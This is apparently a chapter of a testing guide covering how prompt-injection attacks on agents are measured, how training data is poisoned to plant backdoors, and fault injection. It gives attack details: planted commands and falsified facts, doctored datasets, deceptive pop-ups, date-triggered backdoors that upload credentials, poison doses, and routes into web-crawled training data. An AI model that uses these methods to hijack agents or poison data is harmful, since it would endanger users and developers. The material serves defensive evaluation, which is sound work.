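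The check should examine what the agent did rather than what it says it did. AgentDojo's checks are short programs that inspect the simulated environment afterwards, for example to see whether the agent sent the email. Debenedetti and colleagues did not use another language model as the judge because planted text that fools the agent might also fool the judge.

Testers also need to know whether the agent could have achieved the planted goal. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains that AgentDojo also runs each planted goal as an ordinary user request. If the agent fails even then, its failure to carry out the attack is not evidence that it resisted.

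### Three scores, and why one is not enough

AgentDojo reports three scores:

- Task success without attack is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when nobody has planted anything.
- Task success under attack is the share of attacked cases in which it completes the user's task without harmful side effects.
- Attack success rate is the share of attacked cases in which it achieves the planted goal.

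An agent that refuses every request has an attack success rate of 0%, which is perfect, and so does one that crashes on startup. Only the other two scores, also 0%, reveal that they are useless. Real models show a milder version of this problem, as these 2024 results illustrate:

| Model | Task success without attack | Task success under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command R+ | 25.4% | 25.1% | 0.95% |
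| Claude 3 Opus | 66.6% | 52.5% | 11.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78.2% | 51.2% | 33.9% |
| GPT-4o | 69.0% | 50.1% | 47.7% |

Command R+ had by far the lowest attack success rate, at 0.95%, but it also failed three quarters of its ordinary tasks. Debenedetti and colleagues observe that weak models often fail to achieve the attacker's goal even when they try to. If a model could achieve the planted goals only 2% of the time when a user openly asked, a 0.95% attack success rate would mean that planting the request worked almost half as well as asking openly. Claude 3 Opus is a better example of resistance, since it was nearly as capable as GPT-4o and the attack succeeded against it about a quarter as often.

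Defences can look good for the same reason. One defence scanned each tool result and stopped the agent whenever it suspected an injection. It cut the success rate of attacks on GPT-4o to 8%, but task success under attack fell from 50% to 21%.

The wording of the planted text also strongly affects how often an attack succeeds. Four generic wordings had success rates between 3.7% and 47.7% against GPT-4o, and choosing the best of the four for each case raised the rate to 57.6%. Testing only the weakest wording would have made the agent look much more secure than it was.

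### Document stores and memory

Planted text can also wait. A company's agent may search a store of internal documents, or keep notes from one conversation for use in later ones. For an attack through either route to work, the text must get into the store, the agent must retrieve it, and the retrieved text must change what the agent does:

$$P(\text{harm})=P(\text{stored})\times P(\text{retrieved}\mid\text{stored})\times P(\text{acted on}\mid\text{retrieved})$$

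Testers often start with the text already in place, which sets the first factor to 1. That is reasonable if outsiders can edit the store, but otherwise it overstates the risk.

Debenedetti and colleagues describe an attack that AgentDojo doesn't cover. If a user gives an agent several tasks without clearing its context, planted text can instruct it to wait for a task that gives it the tools the attacker needs. The agent behaves normally while reading the hostile page and misbehaves during a later task that involves no hostile content.

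Testing for this takes at least two tasks. In the first, the agent reads the planted text while doing something harmless. In the second, it works only with clean material, and the tester checks whether it pursues the planted goal. The tester then compares the result with runs in which the first task was clean too. If the agent keeps notes, the tester should also inspect them between the tasks, to distinguish an agent that never saved the text from one that saved it but didn't act on it.

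### Planted facts work differently from planted commands

The intruder who attacks the security assistant could leave out the instruction. Their web page could state that the domain belongs to a well-known software company and delivers routine updates. An assistant that never obeys instructions in retrieved text might still believe this and lower the severity rating. To detect the false claim, it would have to check it against another source.

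*When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) compares override commands with falsified content, planting both in synthetic documents that models used to generate compliance paperwork. GPT-4o followed commands to override its instructions in 30% of trials but accepted falsified content in 100%. The newer Claude Sonnet 5 never followed the override commands, and three other kinds of attack each succeeded against it in 5% of trials or fewer. The average success rate across all kinds was 10.7%, so another kind must have succeeded much more often, most likely falsified content.

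### A poisoned dataset for AI researchers

*Distributed Denial of Science* (Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2026) reports the most thorough test of planted facts. It examines whether somebody could mislead scientists who use AI agents by uploading a doctored dataset and waiting for the agents to find it.

They chose five topics, including hiring discrimination and the safety of self-driving cars. For each one, they made two false versions of a real dataset, one contradicting the real data's finding and one exaggerating it. They added invented rows, altered existing values and wrote a misleading description to go with the files. One researcher doctored the data, and another independently wrote the research requests, none of which mentioned a dataset. Anthropic's Claude Code (running Opus 4.7), OpenAI's Codex (GPT-5.5) and Google's Gemini CLI (Gemini 3.1 Pro) then each received three differently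 worded requests per topic. With five repeats, this made 450 runs.

The agents retrieved the poisoned dataset in 84.22% of runs. In 49.56%, they reported the poisoned findings without caveats or suspicion, which is the study's definition of full success for the attack. Another 9.78% were partial successes, where the agents reported the findings with caveats or doubts. The agents flagged a problem with the data in only 6.0% of runs.

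In counts, the agents retrieved the dataset in 379 runs and the attack fully succeeded in 223. The other 71 runs say nothing about whether an agent can recognise bad data, because it never had the data. Among runs that retrieved the dataset, the rate of full success was

$$\frac{223}{379}\approx 58.8\%$$

This calculation assumes that all 223 runs had retrieved the dataset, which follows from how the study defines success. Using 58.8% to predict what would happen if every agent found the dataset requires the stronger assumption that the 71 runs would have gone like the rest. They might not have, because retrieval varied with the topic and wording of the request.

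The agents flagged a problem in only 27 of the runs that retrieved the data (7.12%). They blamed an honest mistake in 23 of these and recognised deliberate manipulation in 4. The attack failed completely in 183 runs, so recognising the manipulation explains very few of those failures. More often, the agent never downloaded the dataset, or it set the data aside for an ordinary reason, such as judging it unsuited to the question.

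Agents reached fewer poisoned conclusions when requests called for critical analysis, although their detection of the fraud showed no reliable trend. Between the plainest request and the most critical one, poisoned conclusions fell from 92 to 40 out of 150 runs, while retrieval of the data fell from 136 runs to 115. Gyevnár and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to agents not retrieving the data, but this appears to be the smaller part, because the share of poisoned conclusions among runs that did retrieve it fell from 68% to 35%. The critical requests apparently made agents choosier about evidence in general, which protected them even when they didn't recognise the data as fraudulent.

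The retrieval rate is the figure least likely to hold in other settings. To avoid spreading false data, the researchers kept the datasets private and gave the agents a special search tool that could find them, with an instruction to use it first. The tool also returned public datasets, so the agents still had to choose, but a real attacker would have to get their data noticed on the open web. All five topics were social questions on which experts disagree or the evidence is mixed, and agents might be harder to mislead about settled facts, such as the boiling point of water.

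In a second set of 450 runs, an instruction to audit each dataset's origins cut full success to zero. But these runs reused the earlier datasets, so nobody had tried to make a forgery that would pass the audit.

### Deceptive pop-ups and attackers who adapt

In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) let the attacker respond to the defence. They tested web-browsing agents with pop-ups that looked ordinary, such as a request to sign in again or confirm that the visitor is human. The pop-up's button led to a fake sign-in page, a page asking for permissions or a file download. The button's destination was in the page's code but not in the screenshot.

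Combining ten websites, six pop-ups and three destinations gave 180 pages for each of two kinds of agent. Computer-use agents see only a screenshot, while browser-use agents also get a list of the page's buttons and fields. Both used Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model. The researchers recorded diversion (the agent reached the attacker's page), engagement (it interacted with that page) and compromise (it completed the harmful step, for example by typing into the sign-in form). With three runs per page, each compromise rate comes from 540 runs.

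They tested 11 defences for browser-use agents and 10 for computer-use agents, first against fixed pop-ups and then against adapted ones. To adapt a pop-up, they gave another language model a description of the defence and had it rewrite the pop-up's text for up to ten rounds, using feedback from each attempt. The table shows compromise rates for four of the defences.

| Defence | Browser-use, fixed | Browser-use, adapted | Computer-use, fixed | Computer-use, adapted |
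|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.3% | Not tested | 92.0% | Not tested |
| WARD-2B, which classifies pages as safe or malicious | 87.0% | 92.0% | 91.5% | 96.1% |
| SnapGuard, which analyses screenshots | 15.9% | 80.6% | 24.3% | 78.3% |
| DeAction, which checks each action against the task | 70.4% | 74.1% | 60.9% | 88.3% |
| In-Context Defense, which shows the agent examples of caution | 90.9% | 95.2% | 36.9% | 69.8% |

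Averaged over all the defences, adapted attacks compromised both kinds of agent about 92% of the time. This makes adaptation look more powerful than it was, because the fixed pop-ups already averaged about 81% and 78%. Most of the defences had little left to lose. Adaptation mattered most for the few that had seemed to work, especially SnapGuard. Nearly all of SnapGuard's alarms came from a check on how visually complex the page was, so it hadn't recognised the deception in the first place. (Adaptive attackers had earlier beaten twelve defences designed for text.)

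For some defences, results depend even more on how openly hostile the test pages are. WARD-2B stopped every attack in an older set of pop-ups that stated their malicious purpose, but missed nearly all of the innocent-looking pop-ups. False alarms also matter. DeAction raised a false alarm in 43 of 60 browser-use runs on harmless pages. Retraining WARD-2B on the attack pages made it stop all of those attacks, but also made it flag many harmless pop-ups.

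The model was much weaker than the best commercial agents, so the rates don't carry over to them. Compromise is also defined broadly, counting any text typed into the fake form, whether or not it was a real password. The agents never saw where the button led, so a careful person looking at the same screenshot might have clicked it too. A simple remedy outside the model is for the browser to check the destination before following the link.

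### How current frontier agents do

Leading commercial models resist planted commands far better than the models of 2024 did, but an attacker's chance of success depends heavily on the number of attempts. Dziemian and colleagues describe a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models without the user noticing. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But participants hijacked Opus 4.5 at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios, or 35%. That 35% is the more relevant figure for a company that wants to know whether a determined attacker can succeed.

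The competition's rates are not estimates of real-world risk, because participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. Few real attackers would have these advantages, so the paper calls its results an upper bound for single-turn attacks. That claim is too strong, because the rates include beginners' failed attempts, and a more skilled attacker could do better.

In another test, by the security firm Gray Swan, attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. If every scenario were equally hard and attempts were independent, at least one of a hundred attempts would succeed 99% of the time. Some scenarios must therefore be much harder to break than others. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent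 Swarms* (2026) uses a score that accounts for persistence, the share of scenarios that withstand the first *k* adaptive attempts.

Results also vary with what the agent is doing. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, withstood all 200 attempts in a coding environment. When it worked through a graphical interface, attackers succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. Extra safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%.

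Newer models resist prompt injection better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios when the model ran in Anthropic's own software. On a Gray Swan test with 15 attempts, the attack success rate was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. A review of a later system card, *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, notes further improvement. However, these tests mostly measure whether planted commands cause a forbidden action. The poisoned dataset contained no such commands, and it still misled agents built on Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 in many runs.

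### Limiting the harm when the model is fooled

Many security engineers would reply that an agent can be secure even if its model can be fooled. If an agent can't send money to a new account without the user's approval, a planted command alone can't make it do so. Dziemian and colleagues also call for defences that restrict what an agent can do and keep untrusted text from controlling it.

AgentDojo includes a simple version. Before reading anything untrusted, the agent chooses the tools its task requires and loses access to the rest. An agent asked to summarise emails, for example, keeps the tool for reading them but loses the one for sending them. This reduced the success rate of attacks on GPT-4o to 7.5%. It can't help when the task requires the same tools as the attack, as in 17% of the cases. An agent that has to pay a bill, for instance, needs a tool that can also send money to an attacker.

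A tester can measure what permissions add by running the same attacks with and without them, and recording separately whether the agent attempted the harmful action and whether it took effect. Suppose the agent tries to make the attacker's payment in 40 of 200 runs, and the payment software blocks 36 of those payments because the recipient isn't on an approved list. The model's failure rate is 20%, but the whole system's is 2%. The tester should then tell the attacker about the list and repeat the test, since the attacker may find a harmful payment to an approved recipient.

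Tests of confirmation steps need human participants, because an approval button doesn't protect anyone if people always press it. The request should show the recipient and amount taken directly from the pending payment, not just the agent's summary, which the planted text may also have shaped. The tester should mix harmful requests with many legitimate ones and count how many of each people approve.

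Ordinary tasks matter here too, because any agent with strict enough permissions is safe but can't do useful work. *StepGuard* (2026) uses a separate model to check each action before it reaches the agent's tools, and measures both attack success and task success. One of its test sets, AgentDyn, includes helpful instructions from third parties, so a system that blocks all such instructions will fail some of the tasks.

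Permissions protect much less well against false facts. The agents that used the poisoned dataset downloaded public data, analysed it and wrote a report, all of which their users wanted them to do. With a confirmation step, a scientist would only have had a plausible report to approve.

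## Poison the training data and measure what the model learns

Text that an attacker plants in a web page may also end up in a model's training data and change the model itself. To find out how much planted text this takes, testers poison a training run and compare the resulting model with one trained without the poison.

### Designing the experiment

The tester needs a harmless substitute for the behaviour they fear. Suppose a company trains the security assistant on past alerts and worries that an intruder could plant examples that teach it to downgrade any alert containing a certain phrase. The tester could instead plant examples that teach it to answer in German when the phrase appears. German answers are easy to count and would do little harm if someone later used the model by mistake.

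A stand-in can also let testers measure the effect earlier. During pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, the model doesn't yet refuse harmful requests, so a tester can't tell whether poison has taught it to comply. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) therefore taught models to produce gibberish or to switch from English to German, which they could measure at any time.

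The German test used a trigger of three Latin-sounding words that almost never occur together in ordinary text. If the model switches language after these words, the poison is the only likely cause. Testers should vary the dose, meaning the number of poisoned examples, separately from the amount of clean data. Otherwise they can't tell whether the number of poisoned examples matters or their share.

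The tester then trains two models, one with the poison and one without, using the same starting point, clean data and training settings. One pair isn't enough, because near the minimum dose the outcome depends on chance. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small open models to make a malicious tool call once the date reached a certain year. (Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more specialised data set.) At one dose, four runs that differed only in their random seed had attack success rates from 23% to 99.7%, although their final training losses were almost identical.

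Let $r_P$ be the rate at which the poisoned model shows the behaviour and $r_C$ the rate for the clean model. The effect of the backdoor is

$$\big[r_P(\text{trigger})-r_P(\text{no trigger})\big]-\big[r_C(\text{trigger})-r_C(\text{no trigger})\big]$$

Suppose the poisoned model answers in German to 80% of prompts with the trigger and 1% of prompts without it. The clean model does so for 5% and 1%, perhaps because the trigger looks foreign. The trigger therefore raises the rate by 79 percentage points in the poisoned model and 4 in the clean one, so the backdoor accounts for 75. Without the clean model, the tester would have attributed all 79 points to the poison.

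The tester also tries near-copies of the trigger to see how precisely the model has tied the behaviour to it. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained agents to run an attacker's command when a request mentioned a file path containing the word "anthropic". After fine-tuning, their largest model ran the command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.2% of requests with paths from the poisoned data and 92.0% of requests with paths it had never seen. The model had therefore learned the general pattern rather than a list of paths.

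### Why functional tests pass a backdoored model

Pallakonda and colleagues made their training data from about 9,000 conversations in which an assistant runs commands for a software engineer. They made a clean copy of each conversation with a date before 2026, and a poisoned copy with a date in 2026 and one extra command that uploaded the user's credentials. The table shows how the resulting models behaved on 1,000 new requests of each kind.

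| Model | Correct tool call, earlier date | Malicious call, earlier date | Malicious call, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, clean fine-tuning | 87.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B, poisoned fine-tuning | 88.0% | 0.3% | 99.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, clean fine-tuning | 87.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B, poisoned fine-tuning | 89.3% | 0.6% | 99.7% |

The poisoned models did slightly better than the clean ones on requests with an earlier date. A company that tested one of them in December 2025 would probably have approved it, and would have started losing credentials in January.

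Reading the model's replies wouldn't have helped either. None mentioned the upload, because the training replies came from conversations without one.

Like functional tests, benchmarks miss backdoors because their questions don't contain the trigger. Souly and colleagues tested a backdoored model with 6.9 billion parameters on eight standard benchmarks, and its scores were all within one percentage point of the clean model's.

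Searching for a trigger by trial and error is impractical without some idea of what to look for. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 1.25 × 10<sup>14</sup> three-word sequences, and a tester who tried a million every second would need about four years. Triggers also don't have to be phrases. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) lists dates, topics, the name of a connected tool and events spread over several turns of a conversation. Matsuoka points out that testers can't certify how a model will behave inside an agent by testing it in a chat window, because the agent exposes it to tools and documents that weren't in the chat.

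A tester who doesn't know the trigger may still see the malicious behaviour, because a poisoned model sometimes shows it without the trigger. When Pallakonda and colleagues raised the temperature to 1.2 to make outputs more random, the smaller poisoned model made the malicious call in 1.28% of conversations without the trigger. Additional training that penalised these calls cut the rate to 0.66%, so an attacker who controls the whole training process can make this kind of testing less effective.

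### How 250 documents affected models of every size

Souly and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained models of each size on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, a common rule for getting the best model from a fixed amount of computing. They also trained models of the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. For each combination of model size and amount of data, they used doses of 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, with three random seeds per dose.

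Each poisoned document began with a passage of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and a long run of random tokens. The team then had each model continue 300 ordinary passages, with and without the trigger at the end, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity measures how hard a text is to predict, so it is high for gibberish. The team counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

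With 250 documents, the attack succeeded at every size, and perplexity rose by more than 200. With 100 documents, it failed. The poisoned documents had an average length of 1,680 tokens, and the largest models trained on 260 billion tokens, so the dose was

$$\frac{250\times 1{,}680}{260\times 10^{9}}=\frac{420{,}000}{260\times 10^{9}}\approx 0.00016\%$$

For a 600-million-parameter model with the standard 12 billion tokens, the same documents made up 0.0035% of the data.

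An attacker could poison even the largest models with 250 documents, contrary to the assumption that clean data dilutes poison. Earlier research had expressed the amount of poisoned data as a percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. For the largest models, 0.1% would be 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 of these documents. Even the share that worked on the smallest models would be about 5,400 documents for the largest.

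The minimum dose lies somewhere between 100 and 250 documents at every model size, so it could be up to 2.5 times as high for the largest models as for the smallest. But the largest models had almost 22 times as much clean data, so the minimum doesn't grow in proportion to the amount of clean data.

Larger models also tend to learn from fewer examples, which could have offset some dilution. The team's fine-tuning experiments help to separate the two effects by keeping the model the same. The team trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack. This may be because clean examples almost never contain the trigger, so training on them does little to weaken the model's learned response to it.

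The share of poison does matter for general quality. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the training tokens and compared each model's perplexity on clean text with that of a matched clean model. The relative increase roughly followed a power law:

$$\frac{\text{perplexity}_{\text{poisoned}}}{\text{perplexity}_{\text{clean}}}-1\;\approx\;C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

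If the training objective changed smoothly with the amount of poison, the exponent $a$ would normally be 2, and a tenth of the poison would do a hundredth of the damage. The measured exponents were not whole numbers and changed with model size and training time. With an exponent of 1.5, for example, a tenth of the poison would do about a thirtieth of the damage. The paper's proposed explanation is that models learn a lot from rare examples, and a model that gives rare examples more weight also gives poison more weight. Halder and colleagues used larger doses than backdoor studies do and didn't test any triggers, so the law can't be used to predict whether a backdoor will work.

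### Backdoors that do more than produce gibberish

Gibberish is probably one of the easiest behaviours to plant, because almost any nonsense will do. It is also one of the less useful to an attacker, because although it could make a model unusable on a particular topic, the user would notice immediately. For a backdoor that makes an agent take a specific harmful action, the model has to learn much more, which may require more poisoned data.

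Hu and colleagues tested such a backdoor by pretraining agents on 100 billion tokens, of which up to 0.1% was poison. They then put the agents through the usual later stages of training with clean data. The attack worked far better with the ordinary file path as its trigger than with a rare string of symbols hidden in an unrelated task. For their largest model, with 4 billion parameters, the results were:

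| Trigger | Requests with at least one success in 32 attempts | Success rate per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| File path containing "anthropic" | 92.7% | 50.9% |
| Rare string of symbols | 10.5% | 1.8% |

These figures are for the highest dose, about 500,000 documents. With 2,500 documents, ten times as many as Souly and colleagues needed, the model produced the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts for only 1.4% of requests containing the rare string. That result comes from a single training run. The 250-document figure therefore applies to backdoors that make a model output gibberish, and should not be taken as the minimum dose for backdoors in general.

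The way the attacker writes the poison also affects the dose needed. Hu and colleagues tried sample conversations in which an assistant runs the command, and ordinary prose that describes running it as normal practice. For the file path, the conversations scored 3.2% on the same 32-attempt measure, while the prose scored 92.7%. A tester who had tried only the conversations would have greatly overestimated the margin of safety.

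The attack also worked better on larger models. Its success rate with the file path rose from 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters to 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion, with the same amount of clean and poisoned data each time. It would be risky to extend the trend from these three small models to those in commercial use, which are far larger.

In fine-tuning, Pallakonda and colleagues found a clearer threshold. Across 161 runs, no model learned the backdoor reliably from fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when these made up almost half of the data. From about 1,000 examples, success was common. As with gibberish, success depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data, but the number needed was several times higher.

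### When clean data strengthens the poison

Clean data can make a backdoor harder to detect by teaching the model not to misbehave when the trigger is absent. In the runs where the backdoor took hold, Pallakonda and colleagues measured how often it also fired without its trigger. When the clean examples were at least as numerous as the poisoned ones, 31 of 36 models made the malicious call on at most 2% of ordinary requests. When the poisoned examples outnumbered the clean ones, only 7 of 27 models stayed within that limit.

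In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that clean data can create a backdoor that the poisoned data alone doesn't. They told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German, then asked it to continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The resulting 5,000 lists contained no German. Earlier research had shown that a model can pass on its habits to another copy of itself through such lists.

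They fine-tuned a fresh copy of Qwen3-8B on the 5,000 lists and asked it ordinary questions. It never answered in German, even when the prompt mentioned Michael. They then repeated the training with 100,000 more lists, which the original model had written for other users without the instruction to speak German. This time, the copy answered in German for 72.0% of the prompts that mentioned Michael and for none of the others.

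Longer training doesn't explain the difference. When the team trained the model on the poisoned lists alone for as many steps as the largest mixture had taken, it still never answered in German. Using 20 times as many poisoned lists without any clean ones raised the rate to 4.0% at most. The team also varied the share of poisoned lists while keeping the total at 30,000. The rate of German answers peaked at 58.7% when 30% of the lists were poisoned, and was zero when all or none of them were.

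The explanation that Clarke and colleagues offer is a regression with two weights. The weight $u$ ties German to the task of continuing lists, and $v$ ties it to the name Michael. A poisoned example contains both features and should produce 1, the full German habit. A clean example contains only the task and should produce 0. With $n_p$ poisoned and $n_c$ clean examples, one can write the quantity that training minimises as

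$$n_p(1-u-v)^2+q\,n_c\,u^2+a\,u^2+c\,v^2$$

Here $q$ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one. The last two terms penalise moving away from the original model. The penalty $c$ is much larger than $a$, because a name is a small part of a prompt and needs a larger weight to have the same effect. An everyday question that mentions Michael contains the name but not the task, so the German habit shows up with strength $v$. Setting the derivatives to zero gives

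$$v=\frac{1}{1+\dfrac{c}{n_p}+\dfrac{c}{a+q\,n_c}}$$

Clarke and colleagues use $a=50$ and $c=1{,}500$ for illustration. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, $v$ is about 0.03 and $u$ about 0.96. The model has learned to link the German almost entirely to the task, so mentioning Michael in ordinary conversation has almost no effect. With 100,000 closely matched clean examples, $u$ falls to about 0.01, because those examples contain the task and no German. Only the name then predicts the German, so $v$ rises to 0.76.

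The predicted 0.76 is close to the measured 72%, but this is weak evidence for the regression because its constants are only illustrative. Its other successful predictions are better evidence. Removing the names from the prompts cut German answers to zero, and so did replacing the clean lists with general instructions, which corresponds to $q=0$. However, the regression can't explain how Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, learned the habit from about 50,000 poisoned lists without any clean data, since it implies that poison alone can never have much effect.

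The effect also occurs outside language models and without number lists. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned a small classifier of handwritten digits on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 with a white patch in one corner and the wrong label "7". When they added the patch to other digits, which they had never poisoned, the classifier called 9.8% of them a 7. Adding 9,000 clean images of the digits 0 to 4 to the training data raised this rate to 60.5%, while adding 9,000 clean images of the other digits instead lowered it to 6.2%. The increase therefore came from the contrast between patched and clean images of the same digits, not from the amount of data.

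Adding clean data had little effect in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. The regression suggests this is because a pretraining set already contains so much ordinary text without the trigger that more of it gives the model almost no additional contrast with the poisoned text.

Two data sets can each pass a company's screening and still produce a backdoor when a model is trained on both. Suppose the company buys the Michael lists from one supplier and the other lists from another. A search for German text finds nothing in either data set, and a trial model trained on either one alone answers in English. Screening therefore has to include trial runs on the final mixture, or on each suspect data set together with clean data of the same kind. Even then, the tester has to mention Michael to see the effect.

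Clarke and colleagues suggest removing features that identify a data set's source, such as a supplier's template, before mixing data sets, but they haven't tested this. In their language experiments, they fine-tuned two small models, so it is also unknown whether the effect occurs in pretraining.

### Does the poison reach the training set?

All these experiments put the poison directly into the training data. A real attacker usually has to publish it and hope that a developer collects it. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimated how likely this is to succeed when the poison is posted in comments on web pages.

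The researchers scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers train on, and found comment sections on 3.4% of them. To avoid harming real sites, they saved copies of the pages and replaced the existing comments with short questions and answers of their own. They then processed the copies with the software and filters used to build Dolma 3, an openly documented training set. The table shows what happens to a million attempts at each stage.

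| Stage | Share that passes | Left from 1 million attempts |
|---|---|---|
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| The comment survives conversion to plain text | 71.9% | 24,400 |
| The page passes rules on length, repetition and similar features | 28.8% | 7,000 |
| The page passes the English-language filter | 40.4% | 2,800 |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 1,300 |

The three filters together let through about 5.5% of pages, so the overall chance is

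$$0.034\times 0.719\times 0.055\approx 0.0013=0.13\%$$

An attacker would need about 190,000 attempts (250/0.0013) for 250 poisoned pages to survive. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with software that posts comments automatically.

An attacker who skipped pages without a comment section would need to post only about 6,300 comments to get 250 to survive. But some sites require an account or delete spam, and the estimate doesn't account for defences that are invisible in a saved page. Other developers' crawlers and filters may also let through more or fewer comments.

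A bigger problem is that the calculation combines two different attacks. The 250 documents in the pretraining experiment were mostly gibberish and totaled 420,000 tokens. The comments were readable and averaged 37.5 words, so 250 of them would contain about 9,400 words. Nobody has shown that so little text, scattered across ordinary pages, would plant a backdoor. Gibberish comments might also work less well than readable ones. When Graf and colleagues had a model rewrite poisoned text, as some developers do with their training data, the gibberish disappeared, while about two-thirds of the false claims remained.

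In the same analysis, Graf and colleagues concluded that automatically placed advertisements can't carry poison into the text that models train on, even though advertisers can place their own text on thousands of sites. Common Crawl saves a page before running the scripts that load advertisements, so the saved page has an empty slot where the advertisement would appear. A tester who added the advertisements directly to a training set would have measured a danger that this route doesn't pose.

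Developers may also willingly add poisoned data if it improves their results. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) poisoned 2% to 10% of the examples in benchmarks or in training sets advertised as improving benchmark scores. They tested 30 combinations of task, model and attack. Every fine-tuned model scored higher on the benchmark than its baseline, and the backdoors worked on 82% to 100% of new inputs containing the trigger.

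Some of the gains were large because the developer in the scenario had trained on the benchmark's own test questions. The more worrying gains were on benchmarks whose questions the developer hadn't trained on, where scores rose by between 2 and 37 percentage points and the backdoors worked at least 91% of the time. However, the baseline models hadn't trained on a clean version of the same data, and that training might have raised scores just as much. Wu and colleagues ran each combination only once and didn't test whether developers would really adopt the data. When they used the poison in preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, the backdoor worked at most 30% of the time.

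### What survives later training

Souly and colleagues report in an appendix that their pretraining backdoors did not survive the later training stages that turn a raw model into an assistant.

Graf and colleagues measured a similar decline for an opinion planted in the training data. They trained models on data in which 0.1% of the tokens came from comments that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. They then checked which company's name each model gave a higher probability in new sentences, and compared the results with those of a clean model of the same size.

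| Model size | Shift towards the favoured company after pretraining | Shift after instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 65 million parameters | 18.6 points | 7.4 points |
| 260 million | 19.6 points | 4.9 points |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 points | 2.6 points |

Instruction tuning is fine-tuning on examples of helpful answers, which in this case contained no poison. It removed more of the company preference in larger models, whereas the agent backdoors that Hu and colleagues planted survived clean training and were stronger in larger models. The two studies used different models and training data, so they aren't directly comparable. One possible reason for the difference is that the company preference had no trigger. It appeared in answers to ordinary questions, which instruction tuning changes. A backdoor stays inactive on such questions, so the same training may not remove it.

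Later training on clean data can deactivate a backdoor or strengthen it. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that clean preference training deactivated a backdoor from an earlier stage. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026), Lai, Carlini and colleagues describe a backdoor that fired on at most 0.2% of prompts after fine-tuning. After reinforcement learning on clean data, it fired on 40% to 98% of training prompts, because the planted behaviour earned higher rewards. Testers should therefore measure the backdoor after every stage and base their verdict on the model that users will receive.

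## Break the tools, data feeds and sensors around the system

A system can also fail because something it relies on breaks, even if nobody has attacked it or poisoned its data. The security assistant may look up a domain and get an error, an out-of-date record or no answer. In fault injection, testers cause such faults on purpose to see how the system responds.

### From memory chips to live services

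Fault injection comes from dependable computing, the branch of engineering concerned with machines that must keep working. The faults that worried engineers were rare. A computer might run for years before a bit in its memory flipped, so they flipped bits themselves and checked whether the machine detected the error. *When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recounts that early tools imitated hardware faults in processors and memory, and later ones delayed, dropped or corrupted messages between programs.

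Chaos engineering applies the same idea to live services. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) traces it to Netflix, whose Chaos Monkey tool switched off working servers at random to check that the service survived. A live test can find weaknesses that a test copy doesn't have, but it puts real customers at risk. That risk is much harder to justify for an agent that can send money or close security incidents than for a video service with spare servers, so testers normally inject faults into a copy.

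### What breaks, and for how long

*Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) divides tool faults into content faults, where the response is wrong or unusable, and timing faults, where it arrives late or never. The table applies the paper's six fault types to the security assistant's domain lookup.

| Fault | Class | What the assistant receives |
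|---|---|---|
| Minor mistake | Content | The right record with one character changed |
| Incorrect output | Content | A well-formed record that lists a malicious domain as harmless |
| Invalid output | Content | A number where the record should contain text |
| Explicit error | Content | An "access denied" message |
| Delayed response | Timing | The right record, 30 seconds late |
| Silent drop | Timing | Nothing |

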